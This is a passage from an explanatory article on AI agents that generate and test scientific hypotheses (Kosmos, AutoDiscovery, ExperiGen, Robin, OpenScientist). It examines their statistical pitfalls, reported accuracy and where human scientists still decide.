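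The false findings can also gain support. For each of the nine, there is a 40% chance that at least one of its ten follow-ups will pass by luck, so about four will appear to have a confirmed consequence. An agent reading the record would then have more reason to trust them.

Retesting the 25 findings on new data first would leave about 13 true ones and an average of 0.5 false ones. Only about 3% of the follow-up tests would then be wasted. Retesting takes 25 extra tests and loses about three true findings, unless they are recorded as inconclusive and the agent can return to them.

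An AI system can build a weak result into a larger explanation. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which Edison Scientific's system of the same name looked for genetic variants that protect against type 2 diabetes. The top-ranked variant lay near five genes and might disrupt the binding of 12 proteins that control gene activity. The system searched several databases for links between these genes and proteins and found one significant link, to the protein ATF3 (p = 0.042), based on two of the five genes. If none of the 12 proteins were linked to the genes and the tests were independent, at least one test would reach p < 0.05 about 46% of the time.

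ATF3 then became the first step in the protective mechanism that Kosmos proposed. The researchers' independent evidence supports a role for one of the nearby genes, SSR1, but doesn't test the ATF3 step. Recording the result as "one of 12 candidates, p = 0.042" would have made it clearer how far to rely on that step in the next round.

### Searching for surprise

AutoDiscovery, a system from the nonprofit Ai2, starts with a dataset and no research question (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025, *AutoDiscovery*). It looks for results that change a language model's judgment of whether a hypothesis is true. To measure the change, it prompts the model for that judgment repeatedly (30 times with GPT-4o), runs the test, then gives the model the result and prompts it the same number of times.

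The system turns the answers into two Beta distributions, which are curves showing how plausible each value from 0 to 1 is for θ, the probability that the data support the hypothesis. If k₁ of the answers before the test and k₂ of those after it are "true", the curves are

before: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

after: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

The Bayesian surprise is the distance between them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

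surprise = ∫ after(θ) × ln[after(θ) / before(θ)] dθ

The result counts as surprising only if the average belief also moves from one side of 0.5 to the other.

Suppose 24 of a model's 30 answers are "true" when it is asked whether drug X reduces readmissions. The first curve is Beta(25, 7), with an average of 78%. After the model is given an unfavourable result, only three of 30 answers are "true". The second curve is Beta(28, 34), with an average of 45%, so the result counts, and the surprise is about 7.6. If 12 of the later answers had been "true", the average would have fallen only to 60% and the result would not have counted. If all 30 of the first answers had been "true", the result would have counted only if none of the later 30 were.

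AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree and proposes each new one from the tests and results along a single branch. To choose a branch, it uses a rule common in game-playing programs:

score = surprises in branch / visits to branch + C × √(2 ln(visits to parent) / visits to branch)

The first term raises the score of branches that have produced surprises, and the second raises the score of branches the search has barely tried. With C = 1 and 24 visits to the parent, a branch with six surprises in 20 visits scores 0.86. A branch with none in four visits scores 1.26, so the search goes there next. All surprises count equally, so a belief that barely crosses 0.5 adds as much to the score as a complete reversal.

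When each search strategy tested 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets, this method found 5–29% more surprising results than the others. People with degrees in science or engineering also found 67% of a sample surprising, compared with 11% when the search relied on asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising. These raters were recruited online and typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis, so they were judging whether a claim was unexpected, not whether the analysis was right. They found hypotheses from all the methods about equally interesting.

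### Does surprise favour errors?

A faulty analysis is more likely than a sound one to contradict a correct belief. Two annotators from the AutoDiscovery team checked 175 analyses of one dataset and judged about 98% of them valid. But that figure covers all results, and the share of valid analyses among surprising ones could be much lower.

Suppose 2% of 500 analyses are wrong, an error always reverses the conclusion, and the model's first belief is right 90% of the time. The 490 sound analyses produce 49 surprises, meaning results that contradict that belief, and the 10 faulty ones produce 9. Errors then account for 16% of the surprises. If 10% of the analyses were wrong, half the surprises would be errors. The problem is smaller in fields the model knows less well. If its first belief were right only 60% of the time, errors would account for 3% of the surprises in the original example.

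Low statistical power can cause the same problem without any bug. When a test misses a real effect, the model may treat the non-significant result as evidence against a true hypothesis that it had rated as likely. In AutoDiscovery's runs, more of the surprises were shifts from "supported" to "unsupported" than the reverse. Low power would produce this pattern, but so would sound refutations.

Several of AutoDiscovery's datasets, including those on mortgages, hurricanes and chimpanzees, also appear in the sanity checks by Rewolinski and colleagues, where a different agent sometimes found effects in shuffled data. It would make sense to run a surprising analysis on shuffled data, and write a second program for it, before using its result to generate new hypotheses.

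### Refining a hypothesis after each test

ExperiGen, the system described in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, uses results to refine one hypothesis at a time. One agent proposes a hypothesis about text, images or online behaviour. A second agent defines the features to measure, runs the test, and returns the p-value, the effect size and suggestions for improvement. The first agent then revises the hypothesis, for example by controlling for another explanation. Accepted hypotheses go into a bank, and the next starting hypothesis must be plausible and different from those already in it.

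In a set of speeches from the US Congress, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" seemed to identify Republicans. The first agent noticed that the session might matter and asked for a test that controlled for it. In that test the association disappeared, and it reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority. Members of the majority party use the phrase more, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. An earlier method had accepted the phrase as one of its best predictors.

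The feedback has two weaknesses. The bank passes only accepted hypotheses to the next search, so a later round could propose an idea that an earlier one rejected. When the bank is full, the system keeps the hypotheses that differ most in meaning, regardless of how strong their evidence is.

The Bonferroni correction accounts for revisions of one starting hypothesis, but not for the use of several starting hypotheses. With 20 false starting hypotheses, about one could still enter the bank. The correction also doesn't account for each revision's dependence on earlier results from the same data. The researchers therefore tested the final hypotheses on held-out data, where ExperiGen had two to four times as many significant hypotheses as earlier methods. Data scientists rejected fewer than 5% of its accepted hypotheses, compared with 20–25% for the earlier methods.

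### Many agents, one record

Kosmos uses many agents to run up to ten data-analysis and literature-search tasks in parallel in each cycle. It adds summaries of the results to a shared record, called a world model, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. An average run includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches. Every statement in the final reports links to a paper or to the code behind it.

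In one run, a negative result led to the next hypothesis. Kosmos was investigating why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where Alzheimer's damage begins, are vulnerable in ageing mice. It found that these neurons lose activity in a gene for a flippase, a protein that keeps certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane. It then tested whether other flippases made up for the loss. They did not, and nine had declined too. Kosmos therefore proposed that the fats become exposed on the cell surface, where they signal immune cells to eat the neuron, and found that the relevant genes in those immune cells had become more active.

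Five more runs of the analysis agent on the same data supported the claim, but the researchers had given the agent the claim to check, so these runs are weak evidence. Data from another laboratory's mice are more convincing, although the changes there were smaller. Human brain data showed a similar trend. None of these datasets can show immune cells eating the neurons. Edison Scientific said in November 2025 that it was testing the idea in the laboratory.

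Robin, the earlier FutureHouse system, shares less information among its agents but gets new data between rounds. It runs several copies of its analysis agent on the same measurements, compares their conclusions, and proposes what people should test next in the lab.

In its main demonstration, Robin looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping the retina's support cells clear away debris and suggested drugs that might do so. People tested candidates on cultured cells, and Robin used the results to choose more drugs to test. One of these, the glaucoma drug ripasudil, increased the cells' uptake of debris. Robin also proposed measuring gene activity to look for the mechanism. The results pointed to ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells.

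These new measurements are stronger evidence than another analysis of old data would have been. But they cover only one disease, the system's developers ran the study, and drugs that work on cells in a dish often fail in patients.

### How the claims held up

For Kosmos, outside experts checked 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. Overall, 79.4% held up. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

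| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 73–94% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 63–94% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 33–80% |

The intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume the statements are independent when all 102 come from three reports that Edison Scientific called representative. The gap between analysis and interpretation is still large enough to take seriously. It may understate the problem, because the experts judging an interpretation had to assume that the results it relied on were correct. If each interpretation depends on one analysis and the two kinds of error are independent, only about half of the interpretations would be correct and rest on a correct analysis.

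In one failed analysis, Kosmos had apparently mixed up values from different mice, which turned a weak correlation into a very strong one. In one failed interpretation, Kosmos treated a difference between cooled mice and mice kept warm as an adaptation that protects the brain. A class of fats made up 31% of a group of membrane fats in the cooled mice and 30% in the warm mice, but untreated mice were in between and did not differ significantly from either group. A typical discovery in a Kosmos report contains 25 claims, so about five are probably wrong.

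OpenScientist's case studies show a similar pattern. According to Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026), the version published in *Nature Medicine* in November covers five. The March preprint by Roberts and colleagues features four, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- **Alzheimer's blood tests, 325 people.** The agent identified the same best marker as a separate human analysis. The team first ran it ten times, correcting the instructions and the data as they found mistakes. Besides the blank cells, it had counted duplicate records as different people and used the wrong cutoff for a positive scan.
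- **Survival, 500 people.** A model using blood proteins ranked pairs of people by survival correctly 80% of the time on held-out data, compared with 62% for age and sex alone. It placed third among published models on the same dataset.
- **Neurons with tau tangles.** An expert's recalculated effects closely matched the agent's (correlation 0.98). But the cells came from only eight donors, and the agent treated them as independent. Its proposed mechanism included a gene whose activity differed by about 1%, because that difference was significant.
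- **Multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.** The agent proposed four hypotheses from 99 samples, then tested them on 162 samples from another hospital and on a copy with shuffled disease stages.

The myeloma study is the most informative because it has a negative control. In the real data, the agent supported three of its hypotheses and rejected its claim that the biggest change in gene activity comes between the first and second stages of disease. The change between healthy cells and the first stage was larger. Roberts and colleagues call this a real biological insight. But the same ordering appeared in the negative control, which used shuffled data where disease stage means nothing, so it could reflect something else, such as the number of samples in each group.

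The preprint's results section reports that the shuffled data did not support the three hypotheses that had passed, but the discussion acknowledges that some hypotheses remained statistically supported. The agent noticed that the signal in the shuffled data was weak, but it recommended processing the data differently to recover it. The next round would then have looked for an effect that could not exist.

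Four people, including Roberts, are authors of both the Kosmos and OpenScientist papers, so the two evaluations are not entirely independent of each other.

Unusually, ExperiGen's evidence includes a randomised experiment on a company's website. Its analysis of existing pages suggested that centred sign-up forms with a soft shadow get 3.8 times as many sign-ups. The company sent half its traffic to a page with that design, which produced about 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 for the usual page. This is strong evidence that the new page was better, but it can't separate the effect of the shadow from the effect of centring the form. The experiment also tested only one of the hypotheses ExperiGen produced.

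Five professors also reviewed 25 of ExperiGen's hypotheses about online persuasion. They rated 88% moderately or strongly novel and 76% (19 hypotheses) worth pursuing. The paper's abstract gives the second figure as 70%, which is less likely to be correct because 70% of 25 is 17.5.

### What students found

In spring 2026, ten student teams at the University of Washington spent several weeks checking AutoDiscovery's leads. Ai2, which developed AutoDiscovery, selected four of the projects to describe in *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery*.

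The best-supported lead came from a team designing proteins that switch on in light. AutoDiscovery suggested that the successful designs held the light-sensitive part in place at a few strong points instead of many weak ones. The pattern fitted every design the team had tested in the laboratory, although Ai2 does not say how many. Another team found an apparent exception to an old rule for estimating the charge of atoms, and could find no published explanation. A third found that routine diagnostic tests may speed up battery ageing, but had only a correlation as evidence.

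The fourth team used 24,000 simulated nuclear reactor designs. About half of the hypotheses were illogical and none was worth pursuing. With real reactor measurements, AutoDiscovery produced about 15 possible leads. Ai2 attributes the poor results to the simulated data, saying that the system assesses surprise against real-world measurements. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the lead about atomic charges came from six million simulations. The surprise formula also uses only the model's beliefs before and after a test, not real-world measurements. The model's expectations about those reactor designs may have been poor.

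### What people still decide

Zitnik proposes that AI continually review hypotheses against new results and keep a record linking the two, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. Current systems mostly work this way, though people often do more than the word "autonomous" suggests. For one Kosmos discovery about the order of events in Alzheimer's disease, the researchers ran 35 cycles but preferred the report from cycle eight. They rewrote its titles and summaries, then had Kosmos generate the final report from their version.

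People also have to decide when to stop a search. Scientists who used Kosmos reported more valuable findings from longer runs, but Rodriques and Hinks (2025) warn in the company's announcement, *Kosmos*, that longer runs are also more likely to pursue spurious correlations. They often run the system several times on the same objective to see which directions it takes. As released in 2025, Kosmos could not accept feedback during a run, so a scientist who saw it pursuing the wrong direction had to wait for the run to finish. OpenScientist has since added a mode that accepts feedback during a run.

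Deciding whether a result means what the report claims is harder to delegate to AI, because Kosmos's interpretations often failed. Mitchener and colleagues attribute those failures to confusing statistical significance with scientific value. Setting a smallest effect of interest before the run would catch some of these cases, such as the gene that differed by 1%. It would not help when the effect size is right but the explanation is wrong.

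Someone also has to recognise when more analysis of the same data won't help. In the study of cooled mice, Kosmos concluded that the mice's brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA instead of making new ones. The data included only the amount of each substance at a single moment, not how fast the brain was making it. Further analysis of those data could not have settled the question, but measurements over time might. The battery team similarly needs an experiment that varies how often cells undergo the diagnostic test.

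For drug X, the agent could propose subgroups and mechanisms from the 2023–2025 records indefinitely. The hospitals have to decide which one or two to pursue and what size of effect would change their prescribing. Because of the confounding, the most useful next step may be a randomised trial, which the hospitals would have to approve and pay for.
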